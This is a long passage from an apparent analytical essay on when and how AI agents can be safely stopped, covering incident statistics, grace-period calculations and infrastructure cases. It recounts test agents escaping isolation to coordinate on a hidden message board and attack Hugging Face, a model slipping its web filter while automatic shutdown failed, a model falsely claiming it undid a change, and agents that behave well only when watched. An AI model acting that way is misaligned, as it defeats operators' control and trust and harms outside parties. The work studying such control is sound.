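Perez studied what happens in practice using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,480 incidents, including reported harms and near misses. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop a coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The models labelled whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

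Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80 percent. Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a system after the harm was over did not count. For example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. Perez recorded no stop, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Institutions caused most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts intervened in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, caused the other 32.

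Perez also examined what was missing when nobody stopped the system. In 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal authority to order it (506 cases) or the technology to carry it out (126). With agentic systems, the technology was usually missing instead (30 of 35 cases).

That last result covers more than software agents, because Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, which includes driverless cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, which is too few to establish what software agents usually lack.

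There are also reasons to doubt the coding. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been possible in only 60 percent. Corrected for chance, the agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules registered in advance, but two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. The models were even less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was, and the result for agentic systems depends on that judgement.

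The 80 percent figure is more robust. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 82.6 percent involved no stop. However, a case in which an operator halts an agent before it does any damage is unlikely to appear in a database of reported harms, so the figure does not show that people fail to stop four in five misbehaving AI systems.

### A collective of agents with its own message board

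In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that Perez cites. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

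The company under attack could protect its own systems, but it could not stop the agents because it did not control the model, the program or the servers behind them. OpenAI could stop them, but it did not connect them with the intrusion for four days.

The agents had set up their message board in a shared store of software components, which OpenAI had meant them to read but not change. Perez counts this board as another place to apply a halt, in addition to the six. If an operator halts 100 of the 1,200 agents one by one, the other 1,100 can still read what those agents posted and take over their share of the work. Closing only the board would leave all 1,200 running, but they could no longer use it to coordinate. To stop the collective, the operator has to halt the agents and close the board. The operator also has to keep the old messages away from any agent that starts up later, since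 it might read the plan and continue with it.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues had already argued in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that halting a group of agents requires stopping each one and tracking every task it has started or passed to others, so that those tasks can be stopped too. Such tracking is feasible when agents delegate through channels that the operator set up for the purpose. The OpenAI agents used a channel that was never supposed to carry messages, so a register of approved delegations would have missed it.

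### Pause, redirect, stop, reverse

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a principle of interruptibility (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Under this principle, human operators should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. It recommends that developers let operators change an agent's course without ending the whole job, and that they provide a range of responses, from slowing the agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to shutting it down completely.

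Reversal is the hardest of the four to provide. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some actions are irreversible, so an operator cannot always reverse an agent's work. They cite a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into chunks that somebody can undo as a unit. In the illustration, a batch of 500 records could be such a chunk if the database service kept the deleted originals for a while.

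Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls an agent's execution environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects. This may be the company that deploys the agent, the platform that hosts it, or both. But many effects end up in systems that neither controls. If an agent has ordered the wrong parts, the deploying company can ask the supplier to take them back, but it cannot delete the order from the supplier's database.

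Two of the report's other recommendations can conflict unless the steps happen in the right order. Developers should save checkpoints of an agent's memory so that operators can roll it back, and cloud platforms should clear a session's memory when the session ends so that its data doesn't carry over into the next one. But if the only list of queued jobs is in that memory, ending the session erases the list, so someone has to save it elsewhere first.

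### Starting again

An operator who halts an agent by mistake, or who has fixed the fault, will want to restart it. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe resumption procedures after mistaken halts. When an automatic alarm has halted a whole network of agents, they would allow full operation to resume only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence.

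Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models in June 2026 shows one way to restart after a halt. The government had pointed to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked that method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Anthropic and the government could each judge whether the reason for the halt had gone.

An agent stopped mid-job needs more than this, because things may have changed in the meantime. In the illustration, a customer may have moved house or staff may have transferred some records by hand, leaving the checkpoint out of date. If the agent doesn't know whether its last instruction went through, it may also repeat that instruction when it resumes and, for example, pay a supplier twice.

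The operator also cannot rely on the agent's account of what it did. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying existing code. The model changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the model wrote that it had reversed the change, but it had not. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 547 confirmed safety failures from public bug reports on coding tools, 170 of which involved data loss. Users are more likely to report serious failures, so these figures do not show how often agents lose data, but they are reason enough to check before a restart.

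The person who orders the restart also has to prove that they are authorized to do so. Perez recounts the case of a stranger who changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A false order to resume could be just as damaging if the agent had stopped for a good reason.

If the agent won't be restarted, someone has to retire it. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work, but list the steps: deleting or exporting data, revoking passwords, ending background tasks and any agents it has started, releasing rented computers, and preserving the evidence of what it did. In the Claude Code case, releasing the services the agent had set up would have saved the developer most of the $2,400.

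## How to tell whether an agent can simply stop, with research agents as the first case

An operator can take their time retiring an agent, but may have only minutes to decide whether to stop one after a fault. The decision depends largely on how long people can do without the agent's work and how long it takes to get the work going again.

### Time limits in cars, chemical plants and reactors

Engineers in several industries already measure the time between a failure and the harm it causes. For cars, ISO 26262 uses the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from when a fault occurs to the earliest point at which it could lead to a dangerous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval. Suppose a steering fault could push a car into the next lane after 200 milliseconds. If the monitor takes 150 milliseconds to detect the fault,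 the car has 50 milliseconds left to respond.

Process engineers call the equivalent in a chemical plant the process safety time. It is the time between the failure and the explosion or leak that would follow if the shutdown system did nothing.

In nuclear engineering, a grace period is the time during which a plant maintains a safety function, such as cooling, without anyone needing to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary gives 20 minutes to 12 hours as typical. Designers can lengthen the period, for example by adding a large tank of water to absorb heat.

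The intervals for cars and chemical plants start at the fault, when the machine may still be running. An operator deciding whether an agent can stop needs to measure time from the stop. The grace period G is therefore the time from the stop until the loss of the agent's function starts to do harm. The restoration time R is the time from the stop until the function is running again or another competent operator has taken it over.

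### The stopping test

If G is at least as long as R, somebody restores the function before anyone suffers from its absence. The stop is then safe, provided that the operator can deal with the agent's unfinished actions. If G is shorter than R, people go without the function for R − G hours longer than they can afford, and the operator has to weigh that loss against the danger of leaving a faulty agent running. None of the three industries' concepts supplies a formula for this. The following one is a new construction:

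- loss from stopping = l × max(0, R − G) + w
- loss from continuing = q × H

Here l is the loss per hour once the grace period is over, and w is the loss from actions left unfinished. If the agent keeps running until somebody can take over, the fault does harm with probability q, and H is the size of that harm. The term max(0, R − G) is zero when the function returns before the grace period ends, so an early return does not count as a gain.

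Two hypothetical agents each have a fault with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 million of harm if they keep running, so the expected cost of continuing is $50,000 for each.

| | Research agent | Water-pumping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period, G | 7 days | 2 hours |
| Restoration time, R | 1 day | 6 hours |
| Loss per hour after that, l | irrelevant, since G exceeds R | $50,000 |
| Unfinished actions, w | $2,000 | $0 |
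| Loss from stopping | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss from continuing | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Nobody needs the research agent's results for a week, and its operator can restart it tomorrow. Stopping it wastes only $2,000 of half-finished computation, so the operator should stop it. The pumping agent fills a town's water tanks, which hold enough for two hours, and a crew needs six hours to arrive and start running the pumps by hand. Stopping the agent would leave the town without water for four hours, at four times the expected cost of continuing, so the agent should keep pumping until the crew takes over.

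The answer for the pumps depends on how soon the crew can arrive and how likely the fault is to do harm. If the crew could arrive in three hours, both options would cost $50,000. The answer changes if the fault is more than 4 percent likely to do harm, because 4 percent of $5 million is $200,000. For the research agent, the threshold is 0.04 percent, or one chance in 2,500.

The formula uses a constant hourly loss, but the loss would probably rise the longer the town had no water. It also gives a 1 percent chance of losing $5 million the same weight as a certain loss of $50,000, although a town that could not survive the larger loss would pay more than $50,000 to avoid the risk. And it covers only two options, but an operator could also let the agent continue with fewer powers.

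The biggest difficulty is that q and H are hard to know for a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Maintenance records show how often pump bearings fail, but a misaligned agent may behave well whenever it expects to be watched, so a clean record is weak evidence about what it will do next. H depends on what the agent is trying to do as well as on what it can reach. Even the nature of the fault may be unclear at first. Perez notes that the initial account of July's attack on Hugging Face described a single system straying in pursuit of its test objective. In fact, hundreds of agents had joined in.

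An operator doesn't need to estimate q exactly to know whether q is above or below a threshold. Few operators could be confident that a fault they don't understand has less than a 1 in 2,500 chance of doing $5 million of harm, and those who can't be should stop the research agent. For the pumps, the decision depends on whether the same fault has less than a 4 percent chance of doing harm, which is much harder to judge.

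### OpenAI's pauses

Agents doing AI research write code, run experiments and test other models. OpenAI halted much of this work in the summer and autumn of 2026, which gives some evidence about the agents' grace period.

After the July attack, OpenAI paused using its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each workload separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

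The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the domain name filtering and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

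OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out further simulated attacks on the system. The company resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, with the internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Stolte and colleagues report that some engineers similarly require any fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until somebody takes an additional measure, such as an external reset.

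So the restoration time was 11 days, and the grace period was probably longer, since nobody outside the company depends on a model that is still in training. After release, hospitals, shops and other businesses may come to rely on it. The pauses are therefore good evidence only about the research stage, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates from internal and external deployment, with different safeguards for each.

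An agent whose absence does no harm may still be hard to stop. According to Stolte and colleagues, Kopetz calls a real-time system fail-safe only if it can detect a failure and then quickly reach a safe state. On 20 September, OpenAI's training system detected the failure and had a safe state available but took hours to reach it, so by Kopetz's definition it was not fail-safe for that fault.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping such runs faster. The system connects every workload in which the company's researchers run a model, and it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, model output also stops. Engineers call a component fail-silent if it produces no output after a failure, and this design makes sense only where stopping output is safe. In the pumping example, a server crash could cut off a town's water.

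The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, which takes longer to reach. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the alert came after 15 minutes, as it did in September, the run would stop after about 46 minutes instead of two and three-quarter hours. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when little is lost by stopping and nobody knows q.

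Unfinished actions do little harm only while the agents are contained. An agent stopped in an isolated environment leaves behind a half-written file or an interrupted experiment on its developer's machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped containment, and halting them could not repair the damage to another company's systems.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO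 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic postponed starting work rather than interrupting work already under way. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also wondered whether the pause changed little, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose a sham pause announced so publicly.

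Amodei has also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such waits in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In these tests, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model they already use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Each delay is still longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to every new model.

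The older model is a spare. The new model stops performing its function, so it is fail-safe, while the company's research continues at a somewhat lower level, so it is fail-degraded. A fault shared by both models, such as a flaw in the training method, would make the spare unusable too. Research would then stop altogether, but the laboratory would still have its human researchers and would mostly lose time.

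These estimates are discouraging for people who want a pause to give safety research more time, but good news for an operator who has to stop a faulty agent. Perez separates the two problems. Proposals to pace AI development concern how fast capabilities grow and don't address how to stop a system that is already running.

Most agents doing AI research are therefore fail-safe for faults their operators can detect, as long as the agents are contained and the stop mechanism works.

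### Research agents that cannot simply stop

**Live experiments.** An agent that runs a physical laboratory is responsible for the experiments in progress. Suppose it feeds a cell culture that survives 48 hours without fresh nutrients. If the agent stops on a Tuesday, a technician can take over the next morning, so G is comfortably longer than R. If it stops on the Friday evening before a long weekend, R may be 84 hours, and the cells die, losing an experiment that might be worth a few thousand dollars. An agent that cools a heat-producing reaction has a grace period of perhaps minutes, and the loss may be a fire.

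Laboratories can deal with this as chemical plants do, by giving the equipment its own simple controller that closes the reagent valves and keeps the cooling on when the agent stops responding. The agent can then stop at any time because the controller completes the shutdown. Without such a controller, the operator should know before each experiment who can take over and how soon.

**Agents that monitor other agents.** OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors stop while the other agents keep working, there is almost no grace period, because the next harmful action may go unnoticed.

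If agents can stop safely, their monitors don't have to keep running through every fault, because a monitor's failure can trigger the agents to stop. Control Room applies the same principle to its own failure. An operator who wants to shut down everything should halt the agents first and their monitors last. The operator should also know which model the monitors run on, because withdrawing a suspect model everywhere could disable the monitors when they are most needed.

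This arrangement fails if the monitored agent runs the town's pumps, because stopping the pumps is dangerous. Either the monitor needs a backup, or somebody has to accept running the agent without a monitor for a while.

**Security work under attack.** Perez quotes OpenAI as saying that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" together detected and stopped the July intrusion. If the agents had halted midway, the attack might have continued, at least until human staff could do the agents' work. In such a case, G is effectively zero, and R is the time people need to understand the situation and take over.

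OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. This will lengthen R if fewer people practise the work. Relying on models for defence also gives attackers a reason to trigger false alarms, since one that halts every agent would switch off the defence. An agent that only tests defences with simulated attacks does not have this problem, because its tests can wait. Two security agents on the same network may therefore need different rules, and the defending agent may need a different rule at night, when no staff are on duty.

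A pause can also last longer because it halts the agents that would help fix the fault. If engineers need three days to find a flaw with agents and ten days without them, stopping all agents raises R by a week. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the newly secured environments first. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so its safety researchers can use a new model immediately. Early access shortens the repair but relies on the new model being trustworthy enough to help.

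### The race between developers

Many people in the industry would object that stopping research agents puts a company at a serious disadvantage, because its rivals keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, likewise describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI paused training in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

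Part of this cost is commercial. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the competition as a race to "win market share and attract investor cash". A company that releases a product six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, but those customers still get a product and nobody is in danger. Such losses may matter a lot to the company, but they do not make its agents unsafe to stop. If the stopping test counted them as harm, any sufficiently profitable agent would be classed as unsafe to stop, even if stopping it endangered nobody.

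The other version of the argument is about safety. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that a careful developer has about an 80 percent chance of developing powerful AI quickly without disaster, and that any rival has only about 60 percent. If the careful developer alone drops out, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 40 percent. Such an increase would be a real hazard of stopping, so the test should include it.

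Its size depends on how long the stop lasts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer's lead over its nearest rival works like a grace period. A developer with a three-month lead can stop for 11 days or six weeks and still be ahead, but one with a two-week lead would still be ahead after 11 days and behind after six weeks.

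Even when stopping an agent could lose a developer its lead, the loss is not certain. If a pause makes it 5 percentage points more likely that a rival gets there first, then on Dearnaley's figures it raises the risk of disaster by 1 point (5 percent of the 20-point difference). The pause is still worthwhile if running the faulty agent would raise the risk by more than that. The figures are guesses, and 1 point is a lot when the disaster might be human extinction. But the 80 percent assumes a careful developer, and one that keeps a faulty agent running to stay ahead gives up some of the advantage that was supposed to justify its lead.

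The argument is stronger against a halt of several years, which would outlast any lead. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Research would resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other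 ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, which Amodei's proposals would slow to 85 when it needs to stop. In this comparison, stopping makes AI development safe, as it would a car on an empty road. Defenders of the race would answer that other cars are heading for the same edge and will pull everyone over if they fall.

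That answer is much weaker if all the cars stop together. Anthropic has called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, which it thinks would work only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the company really wants this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. The doubts about Anthropic's own delay show that verification is far off, since outsiders could not tell whether the company's computers were idle or doing other work.

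Stopping a single faulty agent needs no such agreement. A company can halt it today, repair it and restart it before competitors catch up. The delay still costs money, so whoever is in charge is tempted to let a suspicious run continue until morning. OpenAI's 30-minute rule removes some of that discretion, but the people who decide whether an alarm is false still work for the company that bears the cost.

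## Agents that run infrastructure or do economic work

Most research agents can stop because nobody needs their results this week. Agents in power companies and banks serve people who are using electricity or waiting for a payment right now, so the grace period can be far shorter. It still depends on the agent's job, since an agent that writes a power company's maintenance reports can probably stop for a month.

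### Advising, adjusting and balancing

An agent in a power station or factory might only advise the operators. It might instead adjust settings, such as a target temperature, that a simpler controller then maintains. Or it might control a process directly, making continual corrections to keep it stable.

When an agent helps run a reactor that gives off heat and needs constant cooling, the effect of the agent stopping depends on its role. If it only advises, the operators lose a second opinion. If it sets the target temperature, the ordinary controller keeps using the last target, which is fine until the next batch needs a different one. If the agent itself opens and closes the cooling valve, the valve stays where it was and the reactor may overheat within minutes.

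| The agent's job | What still works when it goes silent | Rough grace period | Who can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | the staff and the normal controls | days or weeks | the staff, who were in charge already |
| Adjusting settings | a controller that holds the last setting | until conditions change, often hours | an operator who can change the settings by hand |
| Holding a process in balance | protective equipment, such as relief valves | seconds or minutes | another automatic controller, since people are usually too slow |

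The grace period is shorter if the agent's last setting was wrong. A controller will hold a target that is 40 degrees too high as reliably as a correct one, so whoever halts the agent has to check the settings it left behind. A correct setting can also become harmful later. Suppose an agent tells 50,000 electric cars to charge at 7 kilowatts each on a sunny afternoon, when power is plentiful, and then stops sending commands. If the cars are still charging at the evening peak, they add 350 megawatts to demand, about the output of a mid-sized gas power station. An instruction to charge only until four o'clock would prevent this.

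### Power and industrial control

Electricity supply has to match demand almost continuously. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls, and conventional controllers on the generators respond within seconds. An agent that forecasts tomorrow's demand can stop for hours without affecting these controllers, but an agent that replaced them could stop only if a substitute took over.

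*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI in computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies, representing seven countries in all. They recommend limiting AI's active control of such equipment unless a human is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. AI may also respond too slowly for some processes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

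In their voluntary guidance, the agencies place most language models and agents in a company's business networks, and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. If companies follow it, the hardest cases, in which an AI agent keeps a physical process in balance, will be rare.

CISA also tells operators to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, the agent can then be fail-safe while the plant is fail-operational or fail-degraded.

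A grace period can be long. In a fictional example from the guidance, a company wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If the system stops for a week, a warning due on the first day arrives a week late, which still leaves 23 days to repair the generator.

### Agents that advise plant operators

An agent that advises operators matters most during an emergency, when they may act on its recommendations. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing such recommendations. The framework evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can correctly identify a cooling failure and still recommend a step that breaks procedure or relies on a faulty sensor.

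The framework gives an agent one of three levels of authority. An advisory agent may explain and recommend checks but may not instruct the plant directly. A supervised agent may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. A constrained autonomous agent may propose actions from a predefined list, within fixed operating limits. An agent's authority can shrink during an emergency, for example when sensor readings become unreliable, but a model-generated argument for more authority cannot expand it.

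Misra and colleagues count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority. In one distillation column test case, the agent is not allowed to make the correction itself and has to escalate. An advisory agent can therefore have a safe state in which it recommends no change and calls for a person.

Holding is safe only while the plant can tolerate a delay. Every recommendation has to pass five checks, including one on its physical consequences over a fixed period, which the adviser cannot shorten to hide a delayed effect. "Hold" might pass when a sensor disagrees with its neighbour and the reactor is stable, but it should fail when the reactor is minutes from overheating.

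A recommendation that fails any of the five checks gets no score. With the framework's own weights, a weighted average would give 80 percent to a recommendation that was perfect except that it exceeded the agent's authority. Refusing to average makes sense here, because efficiency doesn't make an unauthorized action safer.

ADMITBench's first release reports no results for any model, so it does not yet show whether language models hold back when they should. It has plant profiles for only a reactor and a distillation column, both from the same project.

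### Water

Water systems often have a longer grace period than power grids because their tanks and reservoirs store water, as the town's tanks did in the pumping example.

Perez imagines a worse case, in which a misaligned agent controls how a country allocates its electricity and diverts power to its own computers. The desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water shut down. Halting the agent does not restart them, and they take days to recover.

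Suppose the country stores enough water for two days and the plants need five days to restart. People then face three days without enough water, even if the agent stops cleanly. The operator should still halt the agent immediately, since the plants can't restart while it is taking their power. But reserving electricity for the plants, in a way the agent could not change, would protect people better than stopping the agent faster.

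The agent is invented, but a country could realistically lose most of its desalination at once. According to Perez, a cyanobacteria bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. AI was not involved, but any plan that relied on one plant covering for another would have failed.

### Cloud operations

An agent that manages a company's rented servers might restart the ones that crash and add more when traffic grows. If the agent stops working on a quiet night, the website stays up at first. This grace period ends when a server crashes or traffic rises in the morning, so nobody can say in advance how many hours it will last.

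Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 shows how this kind of automation can stop safely and how slowly a service can recover. Two programs, neither of them an AI agent, interfered with each other and erased the network address of a widely used database service in Northern Virginia. By Amazon's account, the automation could not repair the error, so engineers had to fix it by hand. The company then disabled that automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, which was possible because existing addresses keep working without the program that manages them.

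The engineers restored the address in under three hours, but customers could not reliably start new servers until more than 11 hours after that. A system that tracks Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage, and it became overwhelmed trying to reconnect to them all. The restoration time R therefore has to include the time it takes to clear the backlog.

A company also has to check where its fallback runs. If the agent, the engineers' repair tools and the staff's messaging service all depend on the same cloud region, the engineers may lose all three if that region fails.

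### Trading

A trading agent that stops responding may leave orders at an exchange, where other traders can still accept them. It may also leave open positions, meaning assets it has bought and still holds or has sold and must buy back. The value of these positions changes with the market whether or not the agent is running.

EU Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. This function does not sell shares the firm already owns or reverse completed trades.

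Cancelling every order can increase the danger. Suppose an agent has bought $10 million of shares and has an order waiting to sell $10 million of stock index futures, which would offset losses on the shares if the market fell. If the firm halts the agent and cancels all its orders, and the market then falls by 2 percent, the firm loses about $200,000 that the futures would have covered.

Selling everything automatically is also a poor general solution, because a large, hurried sale pushes prices down and the agent that would carry it out may be the part that is broken. The same regulation also requires firms to plan other ways of managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. A trading agent therefore has a stable stopped condition only if a person or another system can manage the positions it leaves.

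The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it stopped a malfunctioning program too late. On the morning of 1 August, a faulty software update caused its order-routing program, which was not an AI agent, to send millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the program traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had to buy back another $3.15 billion that it had sold short.

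If those positions had grown steadily, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion. Knight's staff first tried to repair the system while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then developed the same fault as the eighth. An agent that trades this fast needs an automatic limit that halts it before anyone works out what is wrong.

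When many traders stop at once, they can hurt people who don't use their systems. On 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell suddenly, many automated trading firms paused trading. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they removed buyers from the market, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. A pause that applied to everybody worked better, as prices in the main stock index future began to recover after its exchange halted trading in it for five seconds.

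### Payments and customer service

An agent that pays a company's suppliers can usually stop for a day or two, because invoices have due dates and staff can make urgent payments by hand. The same agent can stop for much less time on the morning it has to pay 5,000 salaries.

Every payment has to wait for its fraud check, so if a fraud-checking agent stops responding, the bank has to block payments or let them through unchecked within seconds. Blocking them leaves customers unable to buy essentials such as petrol, while letting them all through makes fraud easier. A bank could fall back on fixed rules, such as approving small payments to familiar shops and holding large ones for a person to review. Sardana (2026), in *Mission-Critical AI*, recommends this kind of conventional fallback and argues that reliability in critical systems means continuity of service rather than an absence of failures.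 The article is a practitioner's opinion and gives no data on how well such fallbacks work.

In customer service, the harm usually takes longer to build up. Suppose a company's agent answers 6,000 enquiries a day, and 100 former service staff, who can each answer 60 a day, still work elsewhere in the company. If the agent stops, they can replace it almost completely. If only 10 remain, they can answer 600, and the backlog grows by 5,400 a day. Most of the customers waiting want to know where a parcel is, but someone reporting a stolen bank card can't wait that long, so the company should send those calls to the remaining staff first.

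### Losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US government's order against two of Anthropic's models created an unusual case of many users losing the same model at once. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, on 9 June. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to a news headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply, which left no time to let customers finish their work.

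Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic's other models still worked, so many users had a weaker substitute from the same company. But ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that a software development process used by one of the site's writers stopped completely, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it.

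The withdrawal also affected people who had no direct contract with Anthropic. Some companies use a gateway, a service that passes their requests to models from several suppliers. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that all of them had lost access to the model and that nobody knew whether it would return. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* announced that requests naming Fable 5 would produce an error, while its automatic routing would skip the model. An agent whose program specified only Fable 5, perhaps in a single line, would therefore have stopped, while one that let the gateway choose could have continued with another model.

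Switching to a weaker model is not always better than stopping with an error. If the switch happens halfway through a database change, the weaker model may misunderstand what the first one was doing, whereas an error at least makes the interruption obvious.

When an agent does work that people once did by hand, they may be able to take it over, but only very slowly. Axios reports that in early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months. If the model became unavailable halfway through such a job, the engineers could finish it, but they might need a month.

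### What the withdrawal did not measure

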